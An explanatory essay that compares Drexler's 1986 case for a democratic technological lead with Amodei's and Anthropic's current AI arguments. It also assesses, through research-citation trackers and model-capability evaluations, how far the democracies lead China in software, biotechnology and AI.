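# Can the democracies' lead in software and biotechnology be used to manage dangerous new technologies?

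## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that the world's democracies could use their technological lead to safely manage the arrival of some very dangerous inventions. He wrote that the democracies had led in most of science and technology for decades, and that "we lead today in computer software and biotechnology". Together they were the "leading force", his term for whichever state or group of states first develops a decisive new technology. He saw "no reason why we cannot maintain that lead and use it". Using it meant proceeding slowly with the new technology and building defences against it, without frightening the Soviet Union into attacking first.

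A technological lead here means the time a follower would need to be able to do what the leader can do today. The lead can be in research, working capability or actual use, and a country can have one without the others. Drexler cared mostly about working capability, that is, who would have the machines first.

People still make the argument even though the Soviet Union is gone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, makes a closely related one about artificial intelligence, with China as the rival.

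### Why the leader would need time

Drexler wrote about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things with control over individual atoms. Its central machine is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build objects atom by atom and could copy itself. Copying would make assemblers valuable, because a few could become billions and manufacturing would cost almost nothing. It would also make them dangerous, because a machine that copies itself out of ordinary materials can spread like a germ. Drexler called any self-copying machine a replicator.

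Software and biotechnology matter to Drexler's argument because he expected them to lead to the new technologies. Biochemistry, he wrote, leads in small steps to nanotechnology, and computer technology leads in small steps to AI. Genetic engineers could already make bacteria produce chosen proteins, such as human insulin, and Drexler expected designed proteins to be the working parts of the first crude assemblers. He expected AI to then take over much of the engineering. He therefore saw a lead in software and biotechnology in 1986 as a head start on the technologies that would be decisive in a later decade.

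Defenders need time, he argued, because dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than anything that can stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Building the defences would also require assemblers, so nobody could finish them until dangerous replicators were already possible. Engineers could design the defences in advance, but there would still be a period without them. If a hostile or careless group acquired assemblers during that period, nothing would stop what it released.

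Drexler described in some detail what the leader should do in the meantime. It could keep replicators behind multiple walls or in space, and build them to stop after a fixed number of copies or to depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. It could give the public limited assemblers, able to make houses or computers but not weapons or more assemblers, so that fewer people would have a reason to develop or steal the unrestricted kind. Researchers would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a charge inside that burns the contents if anyone tries to break in. The leader could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers.

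He called these measures delaying tactics and expected others to catch up eventually. His lasting solution was the active shield, an automated defence that protects but can't be used to attack. Against replicators, it would consist of nanomachines that hunt them down much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. The leader might need little calendar time to develop it. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, one year of their work would amount to a million years of engineering. This depends heavily on the speed-up, since without it a one-year lead allows only one year of engineering.

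Drexler has since moved away somewhat from the replicator part of this picture. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) wrote that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. This gives a sensible manufacturer a reason not to build replicators, but it does much less to address the original worry that someone malicious could build them.

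### The options Drexler rejected

Drexler reached his strategy by elimination. He thought the size of the dangers made it sensible to consider stopping development of the technologies, so he first examined ways to do that.

He dealt briefly with personal restraint. Most people are not researchers and so already refrain from the work, and individual scientists can refuse to do it, but others will carry it on.

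Drexler argued against local bans at more length because he expected them to be popular. A law might stop research in a city, a country or even an alliance. But a popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so even its complete success would let a more repressive state take the lead. Drexler thought one could at least make a case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because they can destroy armies and spread terror but can't occupy territory or govern anyone, so a disarmed population could still resist. By contrast, an aggressor with assemblers and advanced AI could rule or exterminate a population however hard it resisted.

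He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but still almost impossible. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can define the work and distinguish it from ordinary industry. No such line separates biochemistry from nanotechnology or computing from AI, and every small advance from one towards the other brings medical, military and economic benefits that somebody will want. A ban would also be hard to verify. Reactors and missiles are large, but replicators would be microscopic and software is intangible, so inspectors could not rule out that a laboratory somewhere (or, in the long run, a hacker in a basement) was close to a breakthrough.

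Suppressing dangerous technologies by force would mean conquering and occupying hostile states that have nuclear weapons. Even if that worked, the rest of humanity would have to trust the conqueror to give up its own research and to monitor the whole planet forever. Any lapse would let a threat grow in secret, and nobody would have been free to develop defenses against it.

The opposite course, an all-out effort by the democracies alone, would not stay secret because too many people would take part over too many years. Soviet analysts would learn that a programme existed but not what it was for, and they would fear a subtle and decisive weapon. Their leaders might then launch a preventive attack, which is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

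Drexler considered trying to extend the balance of power, which had kept a measure of peace for four decades, but objected that the new technologies could advance too quickly. A country could once fall several years behind and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". This is probably the most extreme claim in the chapter, and much of the argument depends on it. If the new capabilities arrive gradually enough that a country a year behind can still defend itself, a balance becomes possible again and the democracies have less need to stay ahead.

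Drexler's book was more favorable to joint development with the Soviet bloc than a reader might expect from a Cold War book. He observed that in arms control each side tries to hinder the other, while a joint project gives them a common goal, a common language of mathematics and diagrams, and results that both can see. The two superpowers had flown a space mission together in the mid-1970s. Real verification of an arms agreement in these fields would also involve very close cooperation, because it would put each side's experts permanently inside the other's laboratories.

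Drexler doubted that cooperation would be enough. Sharing the tools would give both sides fearsome weapons but no shield against them. Like two gunmen with weapons drawn, they would be evenly matched, but the one who shot first would still win. Sharing would also do nothing about third countries, hobbyists or accidents. He therefore thought that a world that chose cooperation would still have to build active shields, and that somebody would have to keep the technology contained until the shields worked.

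### A comfortable lead and an unthreatening posture

Drexler thought the rejected options (selective delay, agreements, military strength and cooperation) could each still contribute if they served the development of shields. He combined them in a strategy with one part for the democracies and one for their opponents.

He wanted the "cooperating democracies", meaning the democratic states acting together as the leading force, to have a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". His reason was as much psychological as technical: "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic". The democracies would use the time to build trustworthy institutions, with checks and balances and open to public scrutiny, to manage first the breakthrough and then the shields. He gave no figure for how large a "comfortable" lead would be.

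Drexler wanted the democracies to keep the initiative while threatening hostile powers as little as possible. He conceded that insisting on the lead made this "doubly difficult". He proposed being open and inviting those powers to take part, and he thought that if the democracies were strong and avoided threatening any government's control over its own territory, their opponents "will presumably see no advantage in attacking". He would have welcomed Soviet cooperation but thought the democracies could probably do without it.

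This is hard to reconcile with a passage in the previous chapter, where Drexler expected the leading force to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage" and, if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, to use its strength to keep any opponent from catching up. The shields' chances of working depend partly on this, because an attacker would then have only the resources it could gather in secret, not those of half a continent. A Soviet planner who read both chapters could reasonably have asked how a power that meant to stop everyone else from catching up could also be unthreatening, and Drexler's strategy does not answer that question.

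### The argument as five premises

With the nanotechnology taken out, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The democracies lead in the technologies that matter.
2. They can keep the lead.
3. A lead buys safety, because the leader can spend the time on caution and on defences.
4. Keeping and using the lead need not provoke rivals into attack.
5. The world can trust the leaders to use it well.

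Drexler supported these claims very unevenly. He asserted the lead in a couple of sentences, without comparing Soviet work field by field, and expected it to last because he saw no reason why it shouldn't. He put most of his effort into arguing that a lead buys safety. He gave non-provocation only a few paragraphs and hedged it with "presumably". On trust, he pointed out that democratic governments can already blast continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because those governments are "fairly tame and stable". He expected democracies to fail through sloth and incompetence more often than through evil, but this is limited reassurance because incompetence could also lead to a failure to contain self-copying machines.

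The premises can also conflict. A rival is likely to see anything the democracies do to preserve their lead, such as withholding knowledge or materials, as a hostile act. It would more easily accept a lead that nobody worked to protect, but the democracies would also be more likely to lose that lead.

All five assume that "the democracies" act as one body. *Unbounding the Future*, the 1991 sequel Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a scenario in which they don't. In its policy chapter, available online as the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, an isolated, defensive Japan builds the first device. A European team follows, and the United States comes a year later with a project funded by its Department of Defense. No great power is particularly hostile, and all have been at peace with one another for years. But they no longer share an enemy, they quarrel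 over trade, and each keeps its methods secret in the name of competitiveness. Military planners discover that a technologically superior power could safely strike first, and the scenario ends in the middle of an arms race. The democracies lead throughout, but their lead doesn't make them safe. This is only a scenario, written when the Eastern bloc was collapsing and many Americans feared Japanese industry, and its forecast of who would lead has not aged well. It still exposes a real gap in the 1986 argument, because the democracies may compete with one another instead of acting together.

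Gubrud, from the same circle, went further in an early objection. In a paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, he warned that failing to look beyond unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for its next great war. He argued that if assemblers are feasible, states will ultimately need an integrated international security system. He admitted that such arrangements would take unprecedented cooperation and could easily collapse.

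### The present-day version

Two terms recur in the current debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run such models.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI for military superiority while offering AI's benefits to any country that supported its aims. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. With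 luck, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

The argument closest to Drexler's appeared in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years gives democracies a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully while still comfortably winning. This buffer is Drexler's comfortable lead, with chip controls as the way to get it. Amodei also rejected the alternatives for Drexler's reasons. If companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a wider halt. A balance of power worried him because each generation of AI helps build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.

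Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, quantifies the lead, which Drexler never did. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI capabilities if they enforce their chip restrictions and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, which means training other models on their outputs. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push firms on both sides into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

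A month later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described the coalition's rules. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Each would stay sovereign, and the coalition would admit less obviously aligned countries that met its standards. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was also calling for pacing, which means slowing capability growth on purpose so that safety work can keep up. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei still wants the democracies to stay ahead of China while they slow down.

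All five premises are there, and so is most of the process of elimination. Drexler's chapter was about AI as well as nanotechnology from the start, so the likeness is more than an analogy between two technologies. The differences are in the circumstances and, less obviously, the aims.

The rival is now China. Anthropic describes it as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories chasing the frontier, and estimates that its best models are perhaps only several months behind. The technology now exists and is on sale. Drexler assumed that some government or group of governments would effectively control the leading force, but private companies build today's frontier models, so trusting the leader means trusting companies as well as governments. Amodei accepts this and lists democratic governments and AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, though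 he calls it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one such company.

The means of holding rivals back have also changed. In Drexler's account, the leader keeps its knowledge secret. Amodei and Anthropic rely on export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods or knowledge to named countries or firms, because they regard chips as the main bottleneck. Drexler thought a ban on nuclear weapons was at least conceivable because bombs need rare isotopes, but that a ban on AI was hopeless because AI needs nothing so distinctive. Though neither Amodei nor Anthropic draws this conclusion, if advanced chips are as scarce and necessary as the case for export controls requires, AI now depends on something comparable to those isotopes, and a verifiable limit on it looks less hopeless than it did in 1986.

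The biggest change is in how to treat the rival. Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. Amodei wants the coalition able to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression", and he has supported using AI to help democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside. The coalition would be open to newcomers, and Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations with China. Even so, these texts would reassure Beijing much less than Drexler meant his to reassure Moscow. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole approach fundamentally flawed and contrary to the United States' own national security interests.

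Anthropic also sells the technology in question. Chip controls and action against distillation would both hold back its Chinese competitors, whatever else they did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have invoked Chinese competition since 2018 to fend off regulation and win military business, though it allows that some of the people involved sincerely believe the argument. Amodei fits this pattern only partly, since he also asks for binding rules that would let the government block the release of his own company's models. Readers can check the logic of his argument, but Anthropic's estimates of how far behind China is, and of how much of its laboratories' progress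 comes from copying, need confirmation from people with less to gain.

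## How far did the democracies lead in 1986, and how far do they lead now?

Drexler was right that the democracies led the Soviet Union in both software and biotechnology in 1986. The size of the lead depends on whether one measures research, working capability or use. In computing, the Soviet Union did respectably in research, badly in capability and worst in use.

### The Soviet Union and Japan in 1986

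Soviet engineers had started well. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had a stored-program computer running by 1951, and his BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, was an original design that could do about a million operations a second. But the country built several families of machines that couldn't run one another's programs, and it had little software for any of them. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to fix this by copying IBM's System/360. It would work with its East European allies to build a single family of mainframes that could run programs written for the IBM machines.

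The main attraction of copying IBM's System/360 was the software, which IBM and its customers had spent years writing and Soviet organisations could get without paying. IBM announced the machines in 1964, and the first Soviet equivalents reached users in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying more or less guaranteed that this lag of several years in working capability would continue, because Soviet engineers couldn't start until IBM had produced something to copy. It also drew engineers and money away from original designs, and left many Soviet programmers adapting IBM's systems instead of writing their own.

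The planned economy probably did as much harm as the copying. An institute that wrote a useful program had no real market for it, so it had little reason to document the program, maintain it or help others use it. Defenders of the decision to copy could also fairly argue that incompatible machines with almost no software were not a better starting point.

Soviet programming research was much better than this suggests. The Soviet chess program Kaissa won the first World Computer Chess Championship in 1974, though it ran on a British computer. But when Soviet secondary schools introduced a compulsory programming course in 1985, most pupils took it without a computer.

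In biology, Soviet policy damaged research itself. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that plants could inherit characteristics their parents had acquired. He promised that this would allow quick improvements in crops, and Stalin backed him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy made Lysenko's doctrine official, and universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko lost his power only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

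In those sixteen years researchers in Britain and the United States worked out the structure of DNA and began to read the genetic code. A few Soviet geneticists kept working under the protection of physicists, but the country failed to train most of a generation of geneticists. Californian researchers were splicing genes into bacteria by 1973, less than a decade after Lysenko's fall. The Soviet government then spent heavily on molecular biology to catch up. Some of that money went into a secret weapons programme, so outsiders in 1986 could not have known exactly how far behind Soviet biologists were.

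The strongest challenge to American technology in the 1980s came from Japan. Japanese firms took most of the world market for memory chips, and Intel gave up its main line of them in 1985. In 1982 the Japanese government also began a ten-year project to build computers for artificial intelligence, which worried the American and British governments enough to start their own programmes. But Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so its rise threatened only the American lead. Drexler's claim about the democracies as a group was therefore safer than a claim about the United States alone.

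China hardly figured in such comparisons. Its government started the 863 Program in March 1986, the same year Drexler's book came out, to catch up in fields including biotechnology and information technology.

### Counting the most-cited papers

The best-known attempt to measure today's lead is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on defence and security. It measures only research. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) explains how it works.

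For each technology, ASPI searches the Web of Science, a database of scientific papers, using its own list of terms. It keeps the most-cited 10% of papers, ranking each year's papers separately because older papers have had more time to be cited. Each paper is worth one point, which ASPI divides equally among the authors and then among each author's institutions. On a five-author paper, an author with posts at two universities earns a tenth of a point for each. ASPI then adds up each country's points over five years and ranks the countries.

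| Papers published in | Technologies tracked | China first | United States first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 60 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 5 |

The first two rows come from Wong Leung and colleagues, who applied one method to both periods. The third comes from *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published in December on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. The jump in that row looks bigger than it was because ASPI had added ten technologies, and China led in eight of them. Among the original 64 technologies, the number China led rose only from 57 to 58.

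The last row comes from an update in The Strategist on 31 March 2026. China had overtaken the United States in three fields: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The first two matter most here, because natural language processing is the research field behind today's chatbots and genetic engineering was what Drexler had in mind when he wrote about biotechnology.

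China's rise was gradual. Wong Leung and colleagues found that China led the United States in 28 of the 64 fields by 2013–2017, and in most of the biotechnologies it took the lead only in the second half of the 2010s or later. In chip design and manufacture, American researchers published 35 times as many highly cited papers as Chinese researchers in 2003. China overtook the United States in 2021, but the United States still has the larger total over the whole two decades.

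The March update was mainly about concentration. ASPI gives a field a high "technology monopoly risk" if one country publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. The Strategist reported 41 such fields for China, up from 33, with machine learning among the new ones. "Monopoly" seems too strong a word, because a firm with a monopoly can refuse to sell, whereas anyone with access to the journals can read a published paper. But China does have a large share of the people who know how to do the work in these fields, and other countries can't easily import that expertise.

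### Weighing money, chips and models as well

Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite ranking in the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They compared 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology, and ranked the United States first in all five. They gave it a considerable lead over China in AI but only a narrow one in biotechnology, where they thought China had its most immediate chance to overtake it.

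The compilers collected more than 3,375 data points and grouped them into 48 "pillars", such as computing power or vaccine research. They converted the data to a common scale, multiplied each pillar's score by a weight and added up the results. By default, semiconductors count for 35% of a country's overall score, AI for 25%, biotechnology for 20%, space for 15% and quantum technology for 5%. The compilers call these weights provisional and let users change them. Since the United States is first in every sector, it would stay first overall whatever the sector weights. Changing the weights of the pillars within a sector could move it out of first place, and in biotechnology the change might not have to be large.

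The AI score in the Harvard index shows why the two projects disagree. The United States leads on money, computing power and algorithms, and China leads on data and human capital. The Belfer Center measured human capital in AI by the number of high-impact scientific publications, which is nearly what ASPI counts, so both projects put China ahead on research papers. The United States still comes first in the Harvard index because papers are only one of eight AI pillars.

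Funding is one of the most heavily weighted of the others. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US still ahead of China in tech race* points out that research trackers don't capture this American advantage. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison.

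Money, like research, is an input, however. A country with a large budget and many chips doesn't necessarily have the best working systems, and only some of Harvard's pillars, such as the accuracy of a country's top AI models, come close to measuring how well its systems work. The index therefore mixes capability with potential. Its ranking dates from June 2025. The index also warns that secrecy affects its data. Chinese chip firms have a reason to play down their progress because of American export controls.

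Assessments of who leads in synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, differ widely. In ASPI's tracker, Wong Leung and colleagues credited China with 57.7% of the highly cited research in 2019–2023, more than four times the American share. SCSP's *Key Findings* lists synthetic biology among the fields the United States still leads, because of its strong private companies, foreign partnerships and innovation in the underlying technology. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American policy group that helped pay for the tracker, so it presumably knew the tracker's results. Both assessments can be right if China leads in research and the United States leads in turning research into products.

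Comparing countries by how much they use a technology can give yet another answer. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to CIW. This doesn't establish that China leads in robotics capability, since a country can install robots that others designed, but it does mean Chinese factories are getting more practice with robots than any other country's.

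The Harvard index is the better evidence today for the lead in working capability, which mattered most to Drexler. ASPI presents its tracker as a guide to future capability, so it is more relevant to whether the democracies can keep that lead. Neither project measures a lead in months or years, which someone planning to use the lead to work on safety would need to know.

### Adding the democracies together

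ASPI's headline figures rank individual countries, but the claim is about democracies acting together. Counting the democracies together makes a large difference in some fields and none in others.

For biotechnology as a whole, The Strategist's *ASPI's critical tech tracker updates* (September 2023) combined seven technologies and gave China 27.0% of the highly cited papers, the United States 25.2%, Britain 4.2%, and Germany and India 4.1% each. China ranks first, but the United States and Britain together have 29.4%. Adding Germany brings the total to 33.5%, and adding India brings it to 37.6%.

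The same thing happened in protective cybersecurity, a field close to software. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) gives combined figures for Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership. For papers published in 2018–2022, China ranked first with 22.3%, but the three allies together had 27.8%.

In synthetic biology, the democracies' combined share cannot be larger than China's, because China has 57.7% and all other countries together have 42.3%.

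Machine learning research falls in between. In 2018–2022 China had 33.2% and the three AUKUS countries had 24.5%. The rest of the world had 42.3%, and a few more democracies could very probably have closed the 8.7-point gap. Whether the democracies led therefore depended on which ones joined.

India's membership in a coalition of democracies would matter more than most countries'. In the March 2026 update, The Strategist ranked India second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the 69 technologies that China leads. India is a democracy, but it has no military alliance with the United States and has long avoided joining blocs, so a coalition limited to formal American allies would exclude it.

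These totals can also go out of date quickly. In advanced robotics, the ASPI figures for 2018–2022 put the three AUKUS countries ahead of China, by 33.0% to 27.9%. One year later, Wong Leung and colleagues found them behind. ASPI had improved its search terms, which may explain part of the change. But China's output in machine learning has also risen since then, from less than twice the American output to more than three times, so the allied total for 2018–2022 probably overstates the democracies' position now.

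The Harvard index is more favorable to the democracies. The Belfer Center combined the scores of seven countries that it calls Europe (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Turkey) and found that their total was roughly half the American score and two-thirds of the Chinese one. That puts China's score at about three-quarters of the American score, so the United States and Europe together would have about twice China's score, before counting Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. This comparison is rough, because index points don't add up as cleanly as shares of papers, and some people would not count Turkey as a democracy.

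All these sums assume that the countries pool what they have.

### What citation counts can miss

Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University in Suzhou, thinks the tracker measures academic momentum well but can't capture a country's overall ability to innovate. He also warns against reading the results as a collapse of American power, according to *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a *Nature* news article reposted on e-mc2.gr. ASPI largely agrees, saying that the tracker does not assess the current state of play, though headlines about China's lead rarely mention this.

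ASPI defends its tracker by arguing that good research comes before good technology. It reports in its AUKUS paper that patents cite 80% of the papers in the most-cited 0.01%, 60% of those in the top 0.1% and 40% of those in the top 1%, but almost none in the bottom half. This is decent evidence that highly cited research is linked to patents, but the link weakens quickly as less-cited papers are included. The tracker counts the top 10%, which is ten times as many papers as the top 1%.

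Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips but ranks only seventh in recent highly cited research on making them. Wong Leung and colleagues argue that its industry is still benefiting from earlier research, when Taiwan ranked third (2003–2007) and then, for a time, second. If research generally takes that long to benefit industry, the American research lead of twenty years ago helps explain American capability today, and China's present lead would mostly affect its capability in the 2030s and 2040s.

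That isn't guaranteed, because a country sometimes publishes heavily in a field because it is behind and trying to catch up. Chinese researchers produced about 70% of the highly cited work on advanced aircraft engines in 2023, but China's new C919 airliner entered service that year with engines from a French-American company. China has been much quicker with electric batteries, where it leads in both research and manufacturing. *Tech Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that China has spent decades investing in the "missing middle" between the laboratory and the market. If so, the democracies shouldn't count on China being slow to turn research into products.

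A second criticism is that scientists tend to cite people they know, a habit ASPI itself calls "clubbing". A country with very many researchers could push its own papers into the top tenth largely through domestic citations. ASPI replies that it chose a database with strict editorial standards and left out the separate Chinese and Russian citation databases. This helps against weak journals, but it doesn't stop researchers in good journals from favouring their compatriots.

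One of ASPI's results suggests that the choice of measure affects which country leads. The Strategist reported in December 2025 that the United States employs the largest share of the researchers behind the top 1% and top 10% of papers, even though China publishes more of the highly cited papers in most fields. ASPI bases the employment figures on online profiles that researchers write themselves, so uneven coverage of researchers could explain some of the difference between the two measures.

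Chinese commentators question ASPI's motives. Asia Times quotes a columnist who says that ASPI exaggerates China's lead to push American allies into closer military cooperation, and a pseudonymous writer who claims that 57% of its funding comes from arms manufacturers. ASPI's acknowledgements for the tracker list different backers: the Australian government, the US State Department and SCSP. These backers also have an interest in the subject, and a think tank that calls for more research spending benefits from alarming results. Outsiders can't fully check the counts, because ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent anyone from manipulating future editions. But ASPI used the same terms for both periods, so only a very biased choice of terms could produce a swing from 3 fields to 57.

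The most important criticism for Drexler's argument is that the tracker counts only published research. Wong Leung and colleagues accept that some American defence research may have moved into classified or commercially confidential projects after its published output peaked, but they add that China is probably doing the same. Secrecy is at least as big a problem in AI, where companies now publish little about how they build frontier models.

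## Do the democracies still lead in software?

When Drexler wrote, "software" mostly meant operating systems, programming languages, databases and packaged programs such as spreadsheets. Artificial intelligence was a research field with a small market for expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. Today the word "software" also covers cloud services, which rent out computing power and programs over the internet, and AI models. AI models matter most for his argument, because he expected AI to take over much of the engineering of later technologies.

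### The older layers

American companies still dominate the older kinds of software. Microsoft and Apple supply the operating systems for most personal computers, and Google and Apple supply those for most phones. The three largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are American. Business software is a little more mixed, since Germany's SAP competes with Oracle, Microsoft and Salesforce. Linux, which runs most servers, belongs to no country. A Finnish student started it, and anyone may copy it, including Chinese companies.

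China has its own versions of most of these products. Alibaba runs a very large cloud business, and Huawei developed a phone operating system after American sanctions cut it off from Google's apps in 2019. The American lead here is therefore mostly in how widely the products are used, and measuring that kind of lead in months makes little sense. Chinese engineers can build an operating system, but persuading foreign developers to write programs for it is much harder, which is roughly the problem that led Soviet planners to copy IBM.

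### How many months behind are Chinese models?

Several organisations have measured the lead in AI models' working capability. They find the American model that matches the best Chinese one and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This comparison includes models released up to December 2025.

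The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result from its own tests. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the model solves the problem with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given problem. If DeepSeek V4 solved a problem half the time,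 GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own published results put the model only about two months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, even without meaning to, so unpublished tests are probably better evidence. CAISI has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the American export controls on chips. But it committed to its set of tests in advance.

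The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was somewhat closer to the American ones. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in overall capability. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between two Anthropic models newer than Opus 4.6 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

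The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking alone, using 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a lag of four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results, and doubts that they predict how soon a Chinese model will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

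All these figures measure the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out. The lag then grows until the next Chinese release, so the average lag over a year is larger than the figure for a good launch.

Release dates may also understate the true lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average for this reason, giving a lead of about nine months. The adjustment is one analyst's estimate, and outsiders can't easily check it. Because the nine-month figure builds on Epoch's, the two shouldn't count as separate measurements.

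### Why the gap sounds smaller in the news

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. These figures can't all come from one measure, since the gap would have had to double between March and June and then halve again.

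Stanford's figure relies on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two ratings means anything. The top models are rated about 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means people prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though no model had changed. So the percentage doesn't show how long China would need to catch up.

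Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the test. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparison of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presents this as an overnight reset of the AI race.

A week later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models were able to run any code they liked on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a whole corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. It was probably level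 with the American models at some kinds of coding but clearly behind them at hacking, which is a narrower claim than the Axios headline.

### Open models and Chinese models

Some of the best-known estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. People often treat the lag of open models as China's, because the best open models are now Chinese.

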